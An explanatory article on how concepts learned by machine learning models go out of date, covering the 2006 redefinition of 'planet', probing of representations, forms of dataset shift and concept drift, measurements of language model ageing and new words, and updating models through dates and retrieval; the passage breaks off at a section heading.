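# Fixed and revisable concepts in machine learning: how learned representations go out of date and how they can be updated

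## What a concept is inside a trained model

A machine learning model sorts things using concepts it learned from past data. A concept, such as "planet", "spam" or "factual", is whatever the model uses to treat some things as alike and others as different. Developers usually stop changing a model before the public starts using it, so its concepts stay the same while the world changes and people revise what their words mean. Some research looks for ways to update a concept without damaging the rest of what the model learned. Other research tries to establish when a concept has changed at all, which is hard because a neural network can have a concept in more than one sense.

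### Weights, activations and the training cutoff

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its weights are the numbers that determine how the calculation runs, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the ones in the data. Activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, for a particular input. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word or a sentence. More generally, a representation is any pattern of numbers inside the network that stands for an input or a concept.

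The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the training data. Developers normally freeze the weights when training ends, so after that the model can receive new information only through its context window, the text it can process at one time.

Models with old cutoffs exist, and they behave much as one would expect. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoBERT, a small model with a separate version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. They had each version fill in the name of the president inaugurated after a given election. The 2005 version gives "Bush" for the 2008, 2016 and 2020 elections, while the 2009 version gives "Obama" for 2008. Talkie, a much larger model with 13 billion weights, was pretrained on English-language text published before 1930, according to *Time Machine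 Experiments* (2026).

### The planet that stopped being one

On 24 August 2006 the members of the International Astronomical Union, the professional body that rules on astronomical names, adopted a definition of "planet" at their assembly in Prague. The resolution, which the IAU (2006) published the same day, sets satellites aside and lays down three conditions. A planet is a celestial body that

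- is in orbit around the Sun,
- has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and
- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Eight bodies meet all three conditions. Pluto meets the conditions on orbit and shape but has not cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit, so the IAU put it in a new class, "dwarf planet", along with Ceres and the body now named Eris.

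Until then the accepted count was nine. *Planetesimals To Brown Dwarfs*, written before the vote, quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary* on the major planets, "of which nine are known", with Pluto last in the list. Eris, discovered in 2005, is about a quarter more massive than Pluto, so astronomers had to count it as a planet or find a reason to exclude both. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) reports that they still argue over whether the definition they chose is a good one.

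A model trained only on text from before August 2006 learned a concept of "planet" with nine members, which was correct by the usage of the time. That month the International Astronomical Union changed the definition to exclude Pluto, though Pluto itself had not changed.

### Three ways to have a concept

In the simplest sense, a model has the concept of a planet if it correctly sorts uses of the concept into valid and invalid ones. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that labels each relevant string valid or invalid. The model has the concept if its function matches the correct one, $f^*$.

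A few questions are usually enough to test whether a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku runs 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and someone who can define a haiku correctly can almost certainly recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether that inference carries over to language models. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. On yes-or-no classification, their average failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, or roughly 27 wrong answers in a hundred. They failed 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current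 systems, but they show that a model can define a concept correctly and still misclassify examples of it.

Agreement on familiar cases is also weak evidence that a model has the same concept we do. Talkie's training text describes a solar system of eight planets because it predates the discovery of Pluto in 1930. Talkie should therefore give the same number of planets as modern astronomers without having learned their definition of a planet, and its answer might differ from theirs when the question is whether Eris is one.

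"Having a concept" can also mean representing it inside the network. Early work on word embeddings found that the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman", as if gender were a direction in the embedding space. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, connected this idea to reading a concept from the activations and to changing the output by shifting the activations along the concept's direction. They found such directions in the language model LLaMA-2.

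The instrument for reading is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the standard form,

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations at some layer, $W$ and $b$ are numbers the probe learns, and $\hat{y}$ is its verdict. To probe for "planet", one would record $h$ while the model reads sentences about Mars, Neptune, Sirius and Halley's comet, fit $W$ and $b$ so that the planets fall on one side, and then see on which side Pluto lands.

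Both successful and failed probes can mislead. A failed probe may mean only that the experimenter looked for the wrong category. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for "black stone" and "white stone" reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. Some concepts also can't be captured by a single direction, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The survey concludes that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and data.

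Even a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information it detects. That information may be left over in the activations from earlier processing, without affecting the rest of the calculation. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see how the output changes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments of this kind, with conflicting results. One group concluded that probes can identify features the model relies on, while another concluded that they do not always do so.

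Philosophers and psychologists tend to care most about the remaining sense, in which having the concept of a planet means knowing what follows from something being a planet. *What Is a Concept?*, an essay that surveys the main theories, gives the example of a bird surgically altered to look like a squirrel. People still count it as a bird because their concept includes beliefs about descent and biology as well as a picture of feathers. Having the concept of a planet after 2006 means knowing that a planet is round and dominates its orbit, and that a body can be round and orbit the Sun without being a planet.

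*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reproduces an answer from the language model Llama 2 that sorts Pluto correctly but draws a false inference about it, which shows why these senses of a concept need to be distinguished. The answer states that Pluto is no longer a planet and quotes the IAU's three conditions accurately. It then states that Pluto fails partly because its "size and gravity are insufficient to maintain a spherical shape". That is false, and it contradicts the answer's later classification of Pluto as a dwarf planet, since dwarf planets are nearly round by definition. If a probe fitted to the same model's activations placed Pluto among the planets, where decades of textbooks had listed it, that would not contradict the correct label, because the label, the direction and the chain of reasoning can each come from a different part of the calculation. A researcher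 who reports that the model "knows" Pluto's status should specify which of them the evidence concerns.

### Stale, rigid and unstable concepts

Take a language model with a cutoff in 2005 and ask it how many planets there are. It answers nine. Its concept is stale: it fitted the world, or accepted usage, at training time and no longer does. Staleness is a relation between a concept and a date, and the wrong answer gives no hint of how the model would respond to correction. (The world can leave a concept behind in several formally distinct ways, of which a vote on a definition is only one.)

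We can test whether a stale concept is also rigid by putting the text of the IAU resolution in the context window and asking the model again how many planets the solar system has. If the model now answers eight and reasons accordingly, its concept was only stale. If it still answers nine, its concept is rigid, meaning that it doesn't change even when the model is given good evidence against it.

A tester can then open a new context window and add something irrelevant, such as a long recipe or a user who insists, without giving a reason, that there are seven planets. If the model's count of planets changes, the concept is unstable, meaning that it changes when nothing in the input justifies it.

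A model that changes its answer from nine planets to eight may be making a sound correction in one conversation and showing instability in another, so a tester who records only final answers cannot tell which has happened. It helps to compare the model's responses to relevant evidence and to irrelevant text of about the same length, with enough repetitions to learn how much the answer varies on its own. Before concluding that a concept is rigid, the tester also needs to check whether the model can use the resolution at all. ChronoBERT has 149 million weights and fills in blanks, so if it kept answering nine, poor reading comprehension would be as good an explanation as a rigid concept. The line between evidence and mere pressure is not always sharp. A user who says that astronomers changed the definition last year is offering testimony, which is some evidence, though weaker than the resolution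 itself.

A concept can also be rigid in one sense and easy to revise in another. The best-measured case is a model's notion of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking models directly and by giving them fragments such as "In 1960 there" and looking at the next verb. A model that prefers "was" is treating the year as past, and its present begins at the first year for which it prefers present and future forms. In 13 models without conversational training, that year was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average.

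The researchers then specified a different current year in the prompt. The year models gave when asked changed to the target in 94.6% of trials across 351 target years, while the year implied by their verbs changed in 1.7%. Testing the prompt only by asking for the date would therefore have missed the failure to update the verbs. In one model, OLMo2-7B, the researchers traced the choice of tense to a single direction in the middle layers. Replacing the activations along that direction with those from another year changed the verb. They found no comparably consistent pathway for the stated year.

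### Changes in the code and changes in the content

Because a model's answers can be unreliable, researchers can examine its activations instead of asking it questions. A shift in the representation of "planet" may not mean that the concept has changed, though, and neuroscientists have learned to be careful about making this kind of inference.

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed recordings of hundreds of neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that ran a virtual maze they had already mastered. Many of these neurons fire at a particular place in the maze. Over two weeks, 60% of the neurons with strong location tuning changed the place they responded to, and over 30 days 80% did, but the animals' behaviour stayed stable. Neuroscientists use the term representational drift for this kind of change in the neural activity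 that represents something familiar, when behaviour does not change with it.

When the researchers fitted a linear decoder, which is a probe for brains, on one day and left it unchanged, its error grew with the number of days between fitting and testing. A decoder fitted to each day's data could still recover the mouse's position, and so could one whose weights the researchers allowed to shift modestly between sessions. The brain activity still contained the position, but the code, the particular pattern that carries the information, had changed.

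Researchers have not settled how much of the drift comes from the brain rewiring itself. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of fourteen adults who viewed the same pictures over several weeks, and found that their gaze patterns gradually changed. When the researchers fed the pictures, weighted by where people had looked, into an artificial vision network with fixed weights, its activations also drifted because the input had changed.

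In artificial networks one can prove that code and content separate. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point to the attention layers of a language model, which compare a "query" vector $q$ with a "key" vector $k$ by computing $q^\top k$. In the plain version of attention, one can change the weights so that every query becomes $\Lambda q$ and every key becomes $\Lambda^{-\top}k$, for any invertible matrix $\Lambda$. Each comparison then gives

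$$(\Lambda q)^\top(\Lambda^{-\top}k) = q^\top k,$$

exactly as before, and the network computes the same output for every possible input. But a probe that used to read a concept from the queries as $w^\top q$ now computes $w^\top \Lambda q$, which can be any number at all. The remedy is to replace $w$ with $\Lambda^{-\top}w$, which restores the old reading. An experimenter who kept the old probe would report a changed concept in a model whose behaviour is identical down to the last word.

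One way around the difficulty is to compare the relations among concepts instead of the raw numbers. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B varying numbers of worked examples, had it infer everyday objects from descriptions, and measured how similar each object's representation was to every other's. The similarities with 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with those from 120 examples. Relations of this kind are a better candidate for content than any single vector, but an imperfect one, because a matrix like $\Lambda$ can distort angles and distances without changing the model's behaviour.

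Suppose someone wants to know whether the concept "planet" changed between the 2005 and 2007 versions of ChronoBERT. ChronoBERT's developers, He and colleagues, made each version by training the previous one further, so the way the model encodes concepts has probably changed, whether or not the concept has. Running the 2005 probe on the 2007 model would confuse a change in encoding with a change in the concept. A fairer test is to fit a new probe to each version, using only bodies whose status nobody disputed, such as Mars and Sirius, and then check how each probe classifies Pluto. If the classification changed, the next step is to move Pluto's activations back across the probe's boundary and check whether the model's answers about Pluto change too.

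## How a changing world leaves a fixed concept behind

A frozen model can lose accuracy because people bring it different cases, or because the right answers to the same cases have changed. It needs a new concept only if the answers have changed. The two causes look the same on a chart of accuracy over time, and most measurements of how language models go out of date don't separate them.

### Shifts in the cases and shifts in the answers

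Let $x$ be an input, such as an email, and $y$ its correct label, such as "spam". The cases that reach a model at time $t$ follow a joint probability distribution, which splits into two factors:

$$P_t(x,y)=P_t(x)\,P_t(y\mid x).$$

The factor $P_t(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P_t(y\mid x)$ is how likely each label is to be correct for a given input. Dataset shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution the model is later used on. Statisticians distinguish three forms.

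- Covariate shift is a change in $P_t(x)$ while $P_t(y\mid x)$ stays the same. More of the emails arrive in Spanish, but people would still call the same ones spam.
- Label shift is a change in $P_t(y)$, the share of each label, while $P_t(x\mid y)$ stays the same. Spam grows from a tenth of all mail to half, but spam and honest mail each look the way they did.
- Concept drift is a change in $P_t(y\mid x)$. An advertisement that people used to accept now counts as spam.

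These forms are less separate than the list suggests. Bayes' rule gives

$$P_t(y\mid x)=\frac{P_t(x\mid y)\,P_t(y)}{P_t(x)},$$

so a change in the share of each label usually changes $P_t(y\mid x)$ as well, wherever the input leaves some doubt about the label. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, worked with a collection of tweets by American politicians in which Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, while the reverse held by 2020. Suppose a tweet wishes everyone a happy Thanksgiving and is equally typical of both parties. The chance that a Republican wrote it was about two in three in 2015 and about one in three in 2020. The best guess has flipped, and by the formula that is concept drift, though nobody has changed what it takes to be a Republican.

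### Five changes and what to call them

The standard terms were made for classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and they describe some changes in the world much better than others.

| What changes | Example | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | A country gets a new prime minister | Concept drift, if the question carries no date |
| The mix of cases | More emails arrive in Spanish | Covariate shift, or label shift if the shares of the labels move |
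| The criterion | Astronomers redefine "planet" | Concept drift |
| The senses of a word | "Tweet" comes to mean a post on Twitter | Depends on what the input is |
| The stock of concepts | A new disease needs a name | None of the three |

The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister of New Zealand?" changed in late 2017, when Jacinda Ardern took office. By the formula, this is concept drift, even though the office itself did not change. A model that still names Ardern's predecessor has an outdated fact, but its concept of a prime minister may still be correct.

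Adding a date to a question removes concept drift, though people seldom include one. The answer to "Who was prime minister of New Zealand in March 2018?" will never change, and an older model gets it wrong only because it has no information about that month. A date also helps when a criterion has changed, since the number of planets that astronomers recognised in 2005 will always be nine. Whether a change counts as concept drift therefore depends partly on what the input contains.

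When the criterion for a concept changes, the concept itself has to change. Pluto is the clearer example, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes one with more at stake. In February 2024 the European Union adopted a limit of 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of workers' blood. The researchers indirectly asked the language model Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data they estimate ended around October 2023, whether factory workers at that level needed intervention. The model answered from older American standards, which tolerate more lead, without expressing doubt. This example is less clear than Pluto because American and European regulators set separate limits, so the model may have used the wrong region's standards as well as outdated ones.

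When Twitter's users began to call their posts "tweets", the word kept its older sense of birdsong. This is concept drift if the model's input is the word alone, because the probabilities of its meanings have changed, but covariate shift if the input is a whole sentence, because people began to write new kinds of sentences, such as "the senator deleted her tweet". In both cases the model has to learn the new sense and keep the old one, whereas after the vote in Prague it had to stop classifying Pluto as a planet.

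A classifier that picks from a list of diseases fixed before COVID-19 was named can't label a case of it correctly, because the label isn't on the list. Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift all describe changes in probabilities while the set of labels stays the same. In malware detection, where new families of attack keep appearing, researchers use the term "concept evolution" for the arrival of new classes. The astronomers' 2006 resolution altered the criterion for an existing label, "planet", and also created a new one, "dwarf planet".

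### Two falls in accuracy

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 items into two classes and gets 950 right. Then the criterion changes, and the correct label flips for 100 of the items. If the classifier's errors were spread evenly across the items, it had 95 of those 100 right. Those 95 are now wrong, and the other 5 are now right. It still has 855 of the remaining 900 right, for a total of 860, so its accuracy has fallen from 95% to 86%.

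More generally, if accuracy was $a$ and a fraction $f$ of the labels flips, the new accuracy is

$$a'=(1-f)\,a+f\,(1-a)=a-f\,(2a-1).$$

The loss grows with $a$, from zero for a classifier that guesses at random to the full ten points for one that learned the old concept perfectly.

The assumption that errors are evenly spread affects this result, though. A new definition tends to move doubtful cases such as Pluto, rather than clear ones such as Jupiter, and a classifier is often already less accurate on doubtful cases. If it had only 60 of the 100 flipped items right under the old definition, and 890 of the other 900, its accuracy would fall from 95% to 93%.

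Now leave the criterion alone and change the mix. Say a spam filter gets 98% of English emails right and 80% of Spanish ones. With nine English emails for every Spanish one, its accuracy is

$$0.9\times 98\%+0.1\times 80\%=96.2\%.$$

If the mix becomes half and half, accuracy falls to 89%. The filter hasn't changed and neither has anyone's idea of spam.

Someone monitoring the system would see little difference between a fall of nine points and a fall of seven, but the two need different repairs. The spam filter's concept is still right, and more Spanish training examples would help it, including old ones. After the change of criterion, a tenth of the old labels are wrong, so training on more old data would only reinforce the old concept. A frozen model won't adopt the new criterion unless someone supplies it in the prompt, steers the model's activations or changes its weights.

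Two checks can distinguish the cases. One is to compute accuracy for each group of inputs, which in the spam example would still be 98% and 80%. The other is to have people relabel a sample of old items by present standards and compare the new labels with the originals. Relabeling is more direct but more expensive, and almost no studies of ageing in language models include it.

### How quickly language models age

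Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, compared two language models with 287 million weights each. They trained one on text up to September 2017 and the other on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. They then measured both models' perplexity on news articles and scientific abstracts from those two years. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. It was 6% to 16% higher for the model trained only on older text, depending on the collection, and the gap widened month by month.

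A larger model did not solve the problem. With about 60% more weights, the older model predicted better overall, but its predictions worsened over time at the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller, more recent model outperformed it. Predictions of proper nouns and numbers worsened most.

Perplexity doesn't directly measure anything a user would notice, so Luu and colleagues looked at eight practical tasks. They kept the test items fixed and varied the years of the training labels, so a score could not drop just because one year's test was harder than another's. Over five years, the drop in F1, a common accuracy score that runs here from 0 to 100, ranged from about 1 point for guessing the star rating of a Yelp review to 40 points for guessing a politician's party from a tweet. After training on party labels from 2015, the language model GPT-2 scored 91.4 on tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on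 tweets from 2020, which is about chance. Training on labels from 2020 raised its score on the 2020 tweets to 78.0 but gave only 45.8 on the 2015 tweets, so a model can also do badly on text older than its training labels.

The most thorough measurement so far covers more than a decade of web pages. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, took three large collections of web text, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. For every year in each collection they trained a separate model with 411 million weights, always on the same amount of text, and tested it on text from every year. Let $L(s,t)$ be the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, where loss is the average penalty for giving the actual next word-piece a low probability. They report the excess loss,

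$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t).$$

Some years' text is easier to predict than others', and the subtraction allows for that. If $P_t$ is the true distribution of text in year $t$ and $Q_s$ the one that the model learned from year $s$, the expected loss is

$$L(s,t)=H(P_t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,Q_s).$$

Here $H(P_t)$ is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra loss from predicting with the wrong distribution. The first term is the same for every model tested on year $t$, so it cancels, leaving only how much worse the model from year $s$ fits the text than a model from year $t$.

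In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was also larger when a model trained on an earlier year was tested on later text than the other way round. One likely reason is that people in 2023 still write about 2014, so a model trained on text from 2023 also learns about the earlier year.

The way the collections date their pages probably adds to the imbalance. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models on two-year slices of one of these collections and warn that its dates record when a program copied a page from the web, often long after someone wrote it. A slice from 2023 can therefore contain pages written in 2014, but not the other way around. This mixing also makes the years look more alike than they were, so distance in time may reduce performance more than the measured results suggest.

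Thomas and colleagues then tested models on tasks instead of raw text. They used 13 open models, six of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 19 entries. The tasks came from 12 datasets whose items carry dates, including patents, court citations, medical abstracts and reports of software vulnerabilities. The older the items, the less accurately a model's score on them predicted its score on the next year's items.

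Using the average of all past years to predict the next year's score gave an average error of 3.1 percentage points, while using only the most recent year gave an error of 2.0. Scores also typically changed by 2.0 points from one year to the next, so on most of these tasks they change slowly. Even slow change can mislead someone choosing between models. On the task of guessing a scientific preprint's subject category from its title, the average over past years favoured Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 years tested, but a version of Qwen3 did best in 10 of them.

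Models do not always score lower on newer items, either. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did worse on recent papers than on older ones when they had to identify the paper a passage cited, but they did better on questions drawn from recent news than on those drawn from older news. The training cutoff cannot explain either trend, at least for the version named Sol. Every item in both datasets dates from 2025 or earlier, and *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), a study of new Korean words, gives Sol's cutoff as February 2026. The newer items must therefore differ from the older ones in difficulty or in how much had been written about them. A trend in a model's scores across item dates does not, by itself, show that anything in the model is out of date.

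The cutoff is also less sharp than its name implies. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which answer quality dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events before February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Its developer, Anthropic, had declared a cutoff of January 2025, which matches only the final drop. The model also declined to answer more often in the middle period, so the earlier drop may partly reflect caution rather than missing knowledge. But thinner knowledge of the last year or two before the cutoff would be expected, because people write about an event for years and the training data of a model trained soon afterwards includes only the earliest of that writing.

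### Why a change in the text does not prove concept drift

These loss and perplexity figures show that text changes, but not that concepts change at the same speed.

Some of the change in web data comes from how the data is collected. The web collections that Thomas and colleagues used all draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In 2017 Common Crawl widened its reach to pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of distinct sites doubled in one of the collections and tripled in the other two, and their mix of subjects changed more that year than in any other, though the world's concepts presumably did not change unusually fast that year. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, text that a detector judged to be machine-written also rose sharply in the two collections that cover that period.

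By one measure, filtering the archive differently made two collections differ in 2013 about as much as a single collection changed over the years.

A further difficulty arises with language models, where the input $x$ is the text so far and the label $y$ is the next word. If newspapers write more about Brazil's president than they used to, the probabilities of the words after "President" change. Under the formula, this is concept drift, even though the model's concept of a president needs no correction. The excess loss combines all such changes with changes in which texts people write, so it can't be used to pick out the few changes that involve a new criterion.

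Performance on a task can also stay the same when the text changes. Lazaridou and colleagues asked models with older and newer training data who held various government posts in 2019, and the older the data, the worse the answers. They then asked questions about news articles from 2009 and gave the models the articles to read. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained up to the end of 2009. One year is a short gap, so this is only modest evidence, but it is consistent with the formula, because the articles were new but the rule for finding an answer in an article had not changed.

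Luu and colleagues tested models on two tasks that used tweets. For each year between the training and test data, performance fell by 7.7 points for guessing a politician's party and by about 1 point for deciding whether a name referred to a person, a place or an organisation. The comparison is rough because the tweets came from different collections, but a general change in how people write on Twitter would have affected both tasks.

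Their party task is the best candidate for real concept drift in this literature. Training GPT-2 on unlabelled tweets from 2020 before training it on the party labels from 2015 raised its score on the 2020 tweets only from 48.4 to 50.8. With labels from 2020 and no extra training on unlabelled tweets, it scored 78.0. Unfamiliar language was therefore a small part of the problem. The link between what a tweet says and who wrote it had changed, which is a change in $P_t(y\mid x)$, and the model had not learned the new link. The clues had changed, along with the number of tweets from each side, but the criterion for being a Republican was still belonging to the party. Luu and colleagues say that changes in the task and changes in the language are hard to disentangle, and they did not try to do so.

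Showing that a criterion has changed requires the same item with its correct label at two dates. Such pairs are rare, but the preprint task contains some by accident. The preprint server reorganised its subject codes after the dataset's makers had recorded them. Numerical analysis moved from a computer science code to a mathematics code, and two other fields moved similarly. Thomas and colleagues restored the old codes to keep the labels consistent. If they had used the current codes, a model that had learned the old scheme would have been scored as wrong on papers whose titles had not changed. This is concept drift in the strict sense, and it could not have been detected by measuring changes in the titles' wording.

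### New words

A word that nobody used before the cutoff gives a cleaner test than general text, because the model can't have read about it. Lazaridou and colleagues chose 287 words that were common in the news of 2018 and 2019 but rare or absent in the training data, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018. The older model's perplexity on these words was about 110, against 22 for words in general. Perplexity was 695 the first time one of them appeared in an article, and 76 the second time if the first appearance was still within the text the model could process. If it wasn't, perplexity on the second appearance was above 2,700. A frozen model can thus pick up a new word's spelling from a single appearance, but only while that appearance remains in the text it can process.

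Predicting a word is easier than understanding it, since a model can copy the word from a few lines above. To test understanding, Kim and colleagues collected 4,271 new Korean words and phrases, each with the year of its first known use, and tested 21 models on those from 2020 onwards. They scored words from before and after each model's cutoff separately. In the main test, a model had to define a word, given either the word alone or the word and one sentence that used it. A second model from a different company marked the definitions, and it agreed with a human marker on 81% of a sample.

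| Average share of words defined correctly | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary models, word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| 13 proprietary models, one usage sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| 8 open-weight models, word alone | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| 8 open-weight models, one usage sentence | 31.4% | 15.3% |

Adding one sentence raised the scores of proprietary models, whose weights companies don't release, by about 20 points on words from after the cutoff. The comparison is approximate because a suitable sentence existed for only some of the words. Even with the sentence, these models failed to define two thirds of the later words. They scored 83% on words from after the cutoff when they only had to choose which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence, so a multiple-choice test would have made them look much better. Three of the models were also allowed to search the web,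 which helped more than a single sentence did.

A model can define some words that people coined after its training ended. Some are compounds whose meaning can be guessed from their parts, like one from 2026 that joins "heat wave" and "pauper". Others are harder to guess, such as *gapbunssa*, a sudden awkward silence, which keeps one syllable from each of three words. A word may also have circulated before its first recorded use, so it may have been in the training data. The samples are small for the newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on only 82 words from after its cutoff, and its score of 19.5% on them has a margin of about eight points either way.

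In a year-by-year comparison of five models, each could define only 13 to 30% of the new words from its cutoff year. This agrees with what Pęzik and colleagues found for news events. New words are scarce in the data at first. In the Korean researchers' own collection, words at most a year old at the cutoff appeared in a median of 6 documents, compared with 14 for words at least five years old. A model can lack a concept, or have only a partial version of it, even if the word for it entered the language before the cutoff.

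Kim and colleagues also asked models how a word had been formed, for instance by joining two words or by abbreviating a phrase. Adding the correct definition raised the proprietary models' accuracy by 10.8 points for words from after the cutoff but by only 3.3 points for earlier ones. They conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. But the gap would also appear if a definition adds little when the model already knows what the word means. This second explanation does not predict that the later words would come out slightly ahead once the definition was added, as they did (59.3% to 57.2%), but with so few late words per model, a two-point difference is weak evidence.

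The effect of missing vocabulary is easiest to see over a long span. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models from scratch on Polish text published between 1800 and 1918. In matched sentences, the largest model, with 349 million weights, needed about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode words from after 1918 than words from the period. Two modern Polish models did not show this gap. Each additional bit halves the probability, so at that rate the model assigns a later word ten bytes long about one two-billionth the probability of a period word of the same length.

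### Old words with new senses

Kocur also encountered the limits of dating concepts by their words. To keep later text out of the training data, he compiled a list of words that would identify it. He could not include "Stalin", because the Polish press had printed it as a surname in 1914. A model with a cutoff of 1918 may well have seen the name but would have learned nothing about the man most readers now think of, so a test that looks for unfamiliar strings would not detect the missing concept.

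Changed senses are the least studied of the five changes because they are hard to date. Kim and colleagues deliberately left them out of their collection, pointing out that one can look up when a new form first appeared, but it is hard to say when a new sense of an old word became established. A proper test would need dated sentences that use a word such as "tweet" in each of its senses. The experimenter would check whether a model trained before the new sense spread can infer it from a sentence, and whether a model trained afterwards still understands the old one.

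Existing work falls well short of this. In *The dynamics of meaning through time*, Alrefaie, Salem and colleagues (2025) asked several language models, most of them now long out of date, to describe what a term meant in each decade from the 1920s to the 2020s, and had experts score the answers. GPT-4 did well, and the smallest Llama model scored almost nothing. But the task was to recount a term's history, which a model can do from an encyclopedia article without being able to use the term in its older or newer sense. The study also covered only two terms, "data mining" and "Michael Jackson", and the second is a person's name.

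## Giving a fixed model new information at run time

Developers most commonly deal with a stale concept by adding current information to the context window along with the user's question, without changing the model's weights. This information may be today's date, a web page or a written definition. The method is inexpensive and takes effect immediately, but it works only if the right text reaches the model and the model uses it instead of the outdated information it learned in training.

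### Telling a model the date

Many open models come with a template, code that formats each request and inserts the current date above the user's message. A model can infer from the date that its knowledge is old and that it should search, but the date provides no information about what has changed since the model's cutoff. The adjustment can also be shallow. The models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested stated the new year but seldom changed their verbs to match.

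Changing the date in a prompt can change a model's answers to questions that don't depend on the date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, ran six models on four standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic, instruction-following and programming, and changed only the date. They used settings under which an identical prompt always gives an identical answer. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of questions the computer processes at once. Average accuracy moved by only about two points because most of the switches cancelled out.

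These switches are a mild form of instability, because changing the date is no reason to change the answer to an arithmetic problem. A test of whether a document has corrected a model should therefore use the same date in both runs.

### From query to answer

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents, often the web, and putting the results in the context window. The model decides whether to search and, if so, writes a query. A search engine finds and ranks matching documents, then returns their titles with short extracts, called snippets. The model may then read some of the pages before it answers. An outdated belief can persist through any of these steps.

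If the model doesn't search, it answers from its weights. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites a measurement by Sahil Kale in which four models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed a search. Little prompts a model to look something up when nothing indicates that it has changed.

A model can also write a search query that assumes the old answer. Walters and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna searched PayPal's site for Chriss by name, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered that he was, citing an outdated article. The user had supplied the name, but a query without it would have been more likely to find Lores.

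Ranking may favour old documents too. A standard formula called BM25, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War within A Decade*, use as part of a system for searching records of software vulnerabilities, scores a document $D$ for a query $Q$ as

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\text{IDF}(q)\,\frac{f(q,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}.$$

Here $f(q,D)$ is the number of times the word $q$ occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length, $L$ is the average length, $\text{IDF}(q)$ is larger for rarer words, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. The formula doesn't use the document's date. For a query containing "Chriss", an old profile that repeats the name will outscore an equally long news story that mentions him once, as the man Lores replaced. Web search engines also use other signals, but old pages still reach the top of the results. When Walters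 and colleagues searched for 47 athletes who had recently changed clubs, the snippets included the old club in 33 cases and the new one in 34.

This can matter a great deal in a specialised field. Of some 200,000 vulnerability records published over a decade, more than 30,000 later changed. Zhou and colleagues improved the search and also trained their model to prefer the updated version of a record. Together, these steps raised the correctness of its answers from 0.49 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

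### Pages that models find and don't open

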